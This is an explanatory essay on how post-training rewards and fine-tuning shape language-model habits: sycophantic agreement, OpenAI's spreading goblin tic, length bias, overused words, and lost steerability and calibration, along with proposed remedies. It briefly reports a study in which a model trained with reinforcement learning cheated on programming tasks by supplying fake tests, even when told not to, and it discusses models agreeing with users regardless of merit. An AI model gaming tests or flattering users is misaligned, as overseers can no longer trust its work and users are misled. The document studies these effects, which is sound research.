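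A model also doesn't need reinforcement learning to become this agreeable. In nostalgebraist's earlier run, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, agreed with the user 93% of the time. The figure was 95% for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had only fine-tuned on demonstrations and highly rated responses. Human preferences can bias a model towards agreement under either method, but optimising against a reward can push that bias well beyond the raters' own.

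## How a reward signal spreads verbal habits

Raters might reward agreement for obvious reasons, but other habits are harder to explain. Outsiders can rarely trace them because developers keep their rewards and training data private. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users' examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) include "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

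### From one personality to the whole model

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for "goblin" to be included. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

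The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

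The prompt could have caused some of this difference. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. That training included a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style.

### What the audit compared

OpenAI audited responses that its models wrote during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to those with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

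Comparing responses to the same task keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for the effect of a word. Suppose fantasy stories usually score 8 and answers about tax usually score 5. Goblins appear mostly in stories, so responses that mention them would have a higher average score even if the word had no effect on the reward. Among stories alone, the difference would disappear.

The audit does not establish that the reward favoured the word itself. Responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in a response and scoring it again. Either way, reinforcement learning would make goblins more common, because it raises the probability of the whole response. But if playfulness earned the reward, removing goblins from the data might only lead the model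 to use another creature instead. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor a second training run without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test of whether the reward caused the increase. On the available evidence, the reward was very likely a cause of the increase under the Nerdy prompt, but readers have to trust OpenAI for the scores, the data and the counts. Outsiders could check only the models' responses. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post in which Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted creature words across successive GPT models.

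It is also unclear whether the feedback came from humans. Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked the responses, and some commentators guessed that a few raters loved goblins, but OpenAI does not say whether people or a model supplied the judgements behind the reward. Either could produce a verbal habit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which used model judges, reports that the phrase-repetition score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on one judge-based reward. The score fell to 7.52 with another design, which compared responses in pairs and used a curriculum. The paper suggests that judges overlook repeated wording, so a model can repeat itself without losing reward.

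### Beyond the rewarded prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in samples with that prompt during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% of those without it, both rates would have quadrupled.

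The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can make goblins more likely after another. The formula for the best distribution under a penalty does not predict this spread because it applies to one prompt at a time. Without the Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins got no extra reward, so their best probability under the formula was the same as before.

In the released models, the habit did not reach every user equally. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's chart shows that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures do not contradict OpenAI's result, because they come from finished models with different system prompts, not from samples taken during one training run.

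In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the training prompt affects the spread of a habit of mentioning goblins. They fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on thousands of responses that all mentioned goblins, with one system prompt per run. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After training with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the model mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

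Earlier training changed this result, which otherwise seems to count against OpenAI's explanation. After training under three specific system prompts, goblin mentions averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. When the researchers had first trained the model on goblin responses with no system prompt, the same later training gave 72.8% and 68.0%. Much of that spread came from the first round, which by itself had produced rates above 40%. The habit may therefore be hard to confine to one personality in a model that already mentions goblins in ordinary conversation, and GPT-5.4 came after several models whose goblin use had been rising.

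These goblin experiments used SFT, whereas OpenAI describes reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to study a different habit, cheating on programming problems, where a model could earn full reward by supplying a fake test. After training under a prompt describing an expert programmer, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt forbidding it to cheat. So reinforcement learning under one prompt can spread a habit almost completely to other prompts, as OpenAI reports, though the models and rewards in the two cases were very different.

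### When the habit outlasts the reward

OpenAI describes a loop that can carry a rewarded habit into later training. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the habit by imitation even if goblins no longer earn a reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement of the personality. One would expect this drop when the prompt behind two-thirds of the mentions disappears, even if the model's weights stay the same.

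GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality after its release, but mentions of goblins became more common again. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

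The SFT examples probably passed on the habit, but OpenAI does not say what share of them mentioned goblins, or whether the old reward was still active during GPT-5.5's training. To separate the effects of the examples and the reward, the company would have to train one version with the old reward but with the goblin examples filtered out, and another with the unfiltered examples but without that reward.

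Imitation alone should not make a habit grow. Suppose 2% of a model's responses mention goblins, and the model's responses make up half of the next model's SFT data, while the other half contains no goblins. A model that copies this data faithfully will mention goblins 1% of the time, and its successor, trained the same way, 0.5%. But if developers reuse only the highest-scoring responses, and goblins are three times as common in those, then 6% of the reused half and 3% of the whole dataset mention goblins, so the habit grows. Once the reward no longer favours goblins, the habit fades over several models instead of stopping immediately.

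This makes it hard to trace a habit to its source by looking at one model's training. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. If GPT-5.5 picked up the habit of mentioning goblins through SFT, removing the reward from its own reinforcement learning might change little, even though the habit began with a reward given to an earlier model.

### Longer answers

Outsiders can study reward more directly with open models and public preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this for answer length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets and asked how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

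Researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, and the SFT model writes long answers 20% of the time. If PPO raises that share to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although neither kind of answer has improved. If answers of each length also improve by 0.1, the total gain is 0.7, and about 14% of it does not depend on length.

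They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only on how close they came to a target length. The last two columns of the table show how often OpenAI models, acting as simulated raters, preferred each trained model's responses to the SFT model's.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO preferred to SFT | Length-only PPO preferred to SFT |
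|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | Human raters | 100 to 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack, technical questions | Users' upvotes | 203 to 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 59 to 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

Length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT, but less than half on Stack, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit. Models trained with a reward for length alone won about as many comparisons as those trained with a reward model based on preferences. The extra words may still have been useful, since a longer answer can contain more information. The simulated raters may also have favored longer answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight SFT responses on WebGPT gave longer answers than length-only PPO but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues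 suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add more description to reach the target length.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" traces the tendency toward longer responses mainly to the reward models. In each dataset, the preferred response was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length (1 would be perfect). Balancing the preference data by length removed the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the training data worked better, lowering the correlation to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

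*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a similarly strong relationship between length and reward in 4,000 responses from an SFT model. Researchers were still trying to correct this length bias in 2025. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats length as an accidental correlation in the training data, and its method for making reward models rely less on such correlations worked better than deducting points for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that earlier corrections often assumed a straight-line relationship between length and reward. If the first 100 extra words raise the score a lot and the next 100 hardly raise it, a fixed deduction per word will be wrong for one or the other. The paper instead fits the shape of the relationship, and reports better results with both best-of-N sampling and DPO.

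The evidence that the reward spread verbal habits is strong for these open models, because the researchers could inspect its scores and replace it. The exact shares in the table come from small 2023 models and should not be applied to current assistants.

### Overused words

The evidence that human feedback is responsible is weaker for words such as "delve" and "intricate", which suddenly became more common in scientific writing after the release of ChatGPT. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers human feedback as one possible cause, alongside the choice of algorithm, the sampling settings and an association between these words and science. It notes that the contributions of these causes are difficult to separate.

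In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested human feedback in two steps. First, they had the base and Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had.

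The largest percentages are based on very few occurrences, since 0.6 per million means the word appeared only once or twice in the base model's text. The broader pattern is convincing, but it could come from any part of post-training. Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback, which for Llama 3 means DPO, is the most plausible cause because nobody has shown that instruction tuning leads to overused words. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, which can pass on another model's style and removed most of the variety from one of the Olmo 3 lines.

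In the second step, they tested whether people prefer texts with more of the words that the Instruct model favoured. They prepared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length on the same topics, with one abstract in each pair containing more of these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that often supplies feedback. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

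Even a preference this slight could matter when the weight of the KL penalty, β, is small. If two such abstracts started out equally likely, the probability of the one with more of the words would rise to about 72% at β = 0.1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.01.

However, it is doubtful that the experiment found a preference. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person could give up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the result differs from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

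The results for individual words also fit the explanation poorly. Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, won only 46.6% of their comparisons. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" does to readers who associate it with AI. They had removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words from the experiment for that reason, so it did not test the best-known examples.

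There is even less evidence for whole phrases. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF the probable main cause of the "not X but Y" construction, but acknowledges that it infers this from research on single words. It compared human text with text by instruction-tuned models and did not include base models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and users' reports up to October 2026. It describes the mechanism behind overused words as unsettled and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

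Researchers could count these words after each training stage of an open model such as Olmo 3. If the increase came during DPO, they could repeat that stage with preference pairs in which both responses used the words equally often. If it came during SFT, they would have to examine the models that wrote the examples, since the words may have spread the same way mentions of goblins seem to have.

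## Whether the distortion can be avoided without losing usability

OpenAI tried to stop Codex from mentioning goblins by adding an instruction to its prompt. When an instruction like this works, the habit does users little harm. A habit that no prompt can change is a more serious problem. For example, a model that recommends a detailed itinerary to every traveller can still help people who like to improvise if it drops the itinerary when they ask. If it plans every hour regardless, it helps only people who want their trips planned that way.

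*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse", in which a model's default responses are narrow, from "steerability loss", in which the model increasingly fails to follow instructions to take another view. A model can have one without the other. Most measurements of variety, including those on Olmo 3, cover only default responses, so they do not show whether users could still get the missing answers by asking.

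### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues tested for both effects by training models to take one side on questions that have no correct answer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question about tolerance of uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible.

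For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave 12 runs per model and setting. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

During training they tested the models in three ways. In the default test, they asked only what the model would do. In the steering test, they described one side's principle and told the model to answer accordingly. In the recognition test, they asked which of the two actions fitted the principle. To pass the steering or recognition test on a question, a model had to choose correctly for both sides, so a model that always picks the same action scores 0% and one that picks at random scores about 25%.

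The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 after SFT. It also includes a smaller experiment on political survey questions, in which the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The last column shows the effect of a later repair.

| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
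| Everyday decisions | Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Everyday decisions | Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Everyday decisions | Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Politics | Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Politics | Recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics | Follows instructions for both sides | 46% | 31% | 66% |

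The defaults start at 50% because each figure averages runs trained towards opposite sides. After one-sided SFT on everyday decisions, the models almost always chose the trained side, even when the prompt told them to choose the other. The results were nearly the same for work and family, which the training questions had not covered. The models had apparently learned a general leaning, for example towards fixed plans, and not just answers to particular questions.

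The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side that training had opposed, the average score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after it. The models lost about half their lean towards the requested side, but on average they still argued for it. In multiple choice, the same models failed more than 99% of the time. All the training questions were multiple choice, so the models may have partly learned to pick a certain kind of option whenever they see two. People mostly ask chatbots for text, so the table probably overstates what a user would notice.

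### The effect of a weaker penalty

Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO. At every penalty strength, the model defaulted almost entirely to the side it was trained on, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (Their paper uses the inverse of β, so these settings appear there as 0.5 and 20.) This is good evidence that a developer can give a model a narrow default and still let users override it, although a β of 2 is a far stronger penalty than the usual 0.01 to 0.1.

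The RLHF experiments used Llama 3.1 and varied the penalty β from 0.2 down to 0.001 (5 to 1,000 in the paper's notation). The model defaulted to the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 57% at 0.1, 69% at 0.05, and between 86% and 96% at 0.02 and below. In multiple choice, steerability fell during training at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weaker.

The formula for the best distribution under a penalty suggests why the default changed so little at first. The reward models typically scored the trained side's answer between 0.08 and 0.5 points higher than the other side's. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20, not enough to overturn a starting preference of 50 to 1. At β = 0.02, the same gap multiplies them by about three million.

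Disagreement in the preference data did little to prevent the distortion. When the researchers reversed the labels on a random quarter of the training questions, the trained side was still the default 93% of the time at β = 0.001, compared with 92% when all the labels agreed. The reward model had learned the majority's general position and applied it to most questions, including ones with reversed labels. With 45% of the labels reversed, the trained side was still the default 70% of the time.

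Written answers after RLHF showed a different pattern, in which steering got worse with longer training but not with a weaker penalty. Scores for following instructions fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5. The lowest scores were at β = 0.1 and 0.05, and the score at β = 0.001, the weakest penalty, was 5.38.

The penalty may explain part of this, because the researchers calculated it only from the odds between the two supplied answers. A model could therefore shift probability to unrelated text without being penalized. At β = 0.1, the trained models put an average of only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected 31% of their written answers as malformed. Because these models had lost more than just a viewpoint, the RLHF runs are weaker evidence about steering than the SFT and DPO runs.

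### Restoring the other side

A model might fail to follow a steering instruction because it can no longer recognize which action fits the principle, or because it recognizes the action but keeps to its default. On most of the everyday questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too. To test whether restoring recognition would improve steering, Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama models from one-sided SFT and trained them further on recognition questions alone.

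Steerability on everyday decisions rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. In open writing, the repaired models followed instructions slightly better than the original model, scoring 6.63 on average against 6.28. Recognition and steerability passed 90% after a small number of updates, so the models probably still contained most of what they needed. In multiple choice, users could no longer get the models to choose the other side through prompts alone, but a developer could restore that ability with a little training.

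It is less clear that better recognition was the reason. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and both require an answer that depends on the stated principle, so the extra training may simply have taught the models to pay attention to that principle again. The political results also fit the recognition explanation poorly, because one-sided training improved recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Dierking and colleagues do not claim to have shown that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

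The repair was also uneven. One of the 12 models kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another produced usable written answers only 21% of the time. A developer would need to check that the repair had not damaged something else.

### How closely this resembles real post-training

Dierking and colleagues say that their setup is not meant to represent released models. In a typical run, the same side won on all of the roughly 230 questions, and the model saw each question six times with no other training data. Real post-training covers many tasks, and some of its examples reward the model for taking a view on request, such as writing a speech for one side of a debate or advising a person with particular beliefs. The one-sided runs had no such examples. They are closer to what might happen if a developer repeatedly trained a finished model on a single policy. The researchers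 also ran each setting only once per dimension and side, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

Other studies suggest that ordinary post-training can cause a milder loss. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. Those tasks ask a model to imitate a person based on a few of that person's answers, which suits base models because pretraining teaches them to continue patterns. Dierking and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that during instruction tuning, models relied first more and then less on information in the prompt that contradicted facts they had memorised. If steerability follows the same course, developers could detect the loss by testing steerability throughout training, as they already test accuracy.

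### Confidence as a second test

Calibration raises a similar question of whether post-training only exaggerates a model's confidence or destroys the information behind it. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error is the average of this gap across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

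OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterward. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the theory predicts the same problem wherever β is small enough to turn a modest preference into near-certainty.

Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct if it affects all questions equally. In the example above, dividing the log-odds by about 2.6 turns every 90% into 70% and leaves the model's choices unchanged. But if the model is right 90% of the time on half of those questions and 50% of the time on the other half, and gives 90% to all of them, rescaling can correct the average but cannot show which answers are doubtful. To show that post-training has not destroyed this information, researchers would have to check that the model is still less confident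 on the questions it gets wrong.

A different training objective can correct average calibration. Slocum and colleagues reversed the loss of calibration from DPO by giving more weight to entropy. They started from a model that had been through SFT and tested the resulting models on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with little loss of accuracy, and models trained with a slightly higher entropy weight were also more accurate than those trained with ordinary DPO.

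This result covers single-letter answers, where adjusting the temperature after training also works well. It does not show that a model can express the right degree of doubt in a paragraph of advice. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it does not measure any calibration the model lost before then.

### Changing the reward

One way to restore variety is to change what the reward favours. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward for good responses that were rare in the starting model. From the odds formula, two responses a and b end up equally probable when

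$$r(a)+\beta\log\pi_0(a)=r(b)+\beta\log\pi_0(b)$$

The method takes a good response z that was already likely and uses it as an anchor. A rarer good response y then gets the reward that makes the two sides equal:

$$r'(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In the earlier geometry example, the familiar method stayed 100 times as common as the unusual one because both had a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the new reward for the unusual method is 1 + 0.1 × log 100, or about 1.46. The best distribution then gives each method almost 50%, and wrong answers remain very rare.

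GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method made outputs more varied without lowering their quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It needs only a small change to the reward calculation, so a developer could add it to an existing training process.

The method requires the developer to decide which responses count as good, which is easy for a sum but hard for advice. It can give the extra reward only to responses that appear during training. That reward depends on how improbable the exact text is, so a correct proof can earn more if it is worded awkwardly. A developer who wants different ideas would have to keep odd phrasing from increasing the reward.

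### Changing the penalty

Slocum and colleagues leave the reward alone and give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model gives responses that the starting model found unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. If a share p of raters prefers a response in a two-way comparison, the best distribution is

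$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

With β at 0.1 and α at 1, a response that 60% of raters prefer gets 60% of the probability instead of about 98%, assuming both responses started out equally likely. But the same change weakens the starting model's influence. If that model made a fluent sentence 1,000 times as likely as a garbled one, raising the ratio to the power 0.1 leaves the fluent sentence only about twice as likely. Keeping out bad text then depends almost entirely on the reward. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high entropy weights and that a moderate setting worked best, so they do not recommend full proportionality in practice.

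Soft preference learning has an effect like raising the temperature, but it applies to whole responses. Ordinary temperature changes the odds at every token, so the chance of an error builds up over a response. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, about 18% of responses contain some. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, the share rises to about 87%. One of the paper's short stories about a doctor, generated with DPO at a temperature of 1.4, broke down into fragments of code and random symbols. The stories generated with soft preference learning stayed mostly readable, and they varied in the doctor's name and the relative involved.

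Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. Their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and on six it also beat every sampling method they tried. But they kept β, the strength of the penalty, at 0.1 throughout. Ordinary DPO with a stronger penalty should also give more varied responses, so these results do not show how much a developer gains by splitting the penalty instead of just increasing it.

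In mathematics, the benefit depended on how many attempts the model had. On the hardest school problems, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, because a single attempt was more likely to succeed. Soft preference learning therefore reduces the trade-off between variety and quality, but users who read only one answer are still somewhat worse off.

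### Setting the mix of viewpoints

Entropy rewards any kind of difference, including differences in wording. Dierking and colleagues propose a more specific remedy, in which the developer states how often each viewpoint should appear. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective, minus a penalty of strength κ for departing from that mix. If ordinary RLHF would give viewpoint s a share p(s), and the developer's target share is q(s), the best share is proportional to

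$$p(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\;q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Suppose RLHF at β = 0.1 would give one side of a dispute 98% of the probability and the developer wants an even split. With κ = 0.1, the favoured side gets about 88%, and with κ = 1 it gets about 59%. Responses that express the same viewpoint keep the relative probabilities RLHF would have given them, so a clear argument for either side can still be more likely than a muddled one.

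In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, one judge model picks out the prompts relevant to the chosen dispute, and another places each response on a seven-point scale. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs. One rewarded answers that favoured competition and achievement, and aimed for a spread of views on hierarchy. The probability that the model took the rewarded side by default rose from 43% at the first checkpoint to 97%. On hierarchy, the KL divergence between the model's answers and the target spread fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The other run rewarded indulgence and aimed for a spread of views on individualism. There the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions touched on both subjects.

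These runs show that a developer can pursue a reward on one subject while widening the range of views on another. But training compared the target with the model's pooled answers to all relevant questions. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by telling everyone who asks about a boss to obey and everyone who asks about a teacher to defy them. Dierking and colleagues argue that a spread across questions is the more natural goal, and for some uses it may be, but it does not preserve the minority view on any given question.

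The results also depend on the same type of judge that guided the training, so people might see less variety in the answers than the judge did. The researchers did not test whether these models were easier to steer. Someone still has to choose the mix of answers, and an even split would be hard to defend on a question where the evidence favours one side.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

The easiest remedy is "verbalized sampling", which requires no training and which Zhang and colleagues propose in their 2025 study of raters' preference for familiar text. The user asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The idea is that a model asked for one joke is most likely to give the same joke each time, but a model asked for five is most likely to list different ones. Zhang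 and colleagues report that this gave more varied creative writing than asking directly.

Their explanation for the loss of variety starts with that preference, which Skobelev and colleagues call "typicality bias". Suppose it adds τ log π₀(y) to the reward. For responses of equal quality, the best distribution becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\tau/\beta}$$

With τ at 0.05 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, so a response that began 100 times as likely as another ends up 1,000 times as likely. Training the reward model better would not remove this bias, because the bias is in the raters' choices, which the reward model would accurately predict. MARA's bonus works in the opposite direction to the bias.

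With verbalized sampling, the model has to write several responses for the user to get one, and the probabilities it assigns may not match how often it would give each response or how often people would give it. Less likely responses may also be worse. Different users may still get much the same list, as with the pupils who each ask for ten story ideas.

The remedy seems to conflict with the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues draw from their Olmo 3 experiments, that changes at inference time (when people use the model) cannot fix diversity collapse on their own. They tested removing the Think models' written reasoning, which does not rule out that a prompt asking for variety could help. They also cite a 2025 study by Verine and colleagues, which found that raising the temperature could not recover variety lost in training.

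The claim is therefore too broad for the evidence. To test it, researchers could ask the Olmo 3 models for five different stories in one response and compare the distinct plots with those in five separate responses from the base model. They would also need to repeat the request many times to see whether the model keeps producing the same five plots. The one-sided experiments suggest that prompting has limits, since even a direct instruction failed on multiple-choice questions after enough training. However, the same models could still argue for the other side in open writing.

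### Is the trade-off built in?

Some researchers think the trade-off arises because each response is scored on its own against a single reward. Two copies of a good story get the same total score as two different stories of equal quality, so the reward never favours variety. Any variety has to come from the penalty, so a developer who weakens the penalty to get better answers loses some variety. A single reward also has to combine the judgements of people who disagree, so the majority's position tends to win whenever the prompt does not specify whose view to give. On this account, collecting more preferences of the same kind would only make the majority's advantage more certain.

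Others think the loss results from choices that developers can correct. Skobelev and colleagues brought models close to the human level of repetition by fine-tuning them on enough human answers. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning a model on 1,000 survey records made its answers more realistic on surveys it had not seen. MARA produces an even spread by changing the reward, while soft preference learning and stance-distribution matching produce a wider one by changing the objective. If small changes like these work, developers need not keep the ordinary reward and penalty.

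For default variety, the problem described in the argument about single scores is real but easier to solve than the argument implies. The remedies work by adding information that the raters' score leaves out, such as how likely a response was at the start or how often a viewpoint appears. A model that gives more varied answers will still sometimes give one that raters like less, and the added variety has little benefit when a question has one right answer.

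The case that developers can correct the problem is stronger for steerability. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can give a high score to a good argument for an unpopular view when the user has asked for one. A single reward is therefore enough if the training data include such requests. The one-sided runs included no such requests, and recognition questions alone restored most of the lost ability.

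An experiment on ordinary preference data could show which of the two positions is right. Researchers would train copies of one model with standard RLHF at many values of β, and other copies with each remedy. People would rate single responses for quality and count the distinct good ideas among 16 responses to the same prompt. If, at equal quality, standard RLHF never gave more than three distinct ideas and one of the remedies gave six, the standard objective would be responsible for much of the loss. If every method gave about three ideas at that quality, the trade-off would be much harder to avoid.

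To test steerability, researchers would train half the copies on several thousand additional requests to argue for minority views, rewarding good answers. If those copies followed such instructions as well as the starting model did, even on subjects the added requests didn't cover, the other copies' loss of steerability would come from their training data. If steerability still fell as β became smaller, better data would not be enough, and developers would have to change the objective or accept a weaker push towards what raters prefer.
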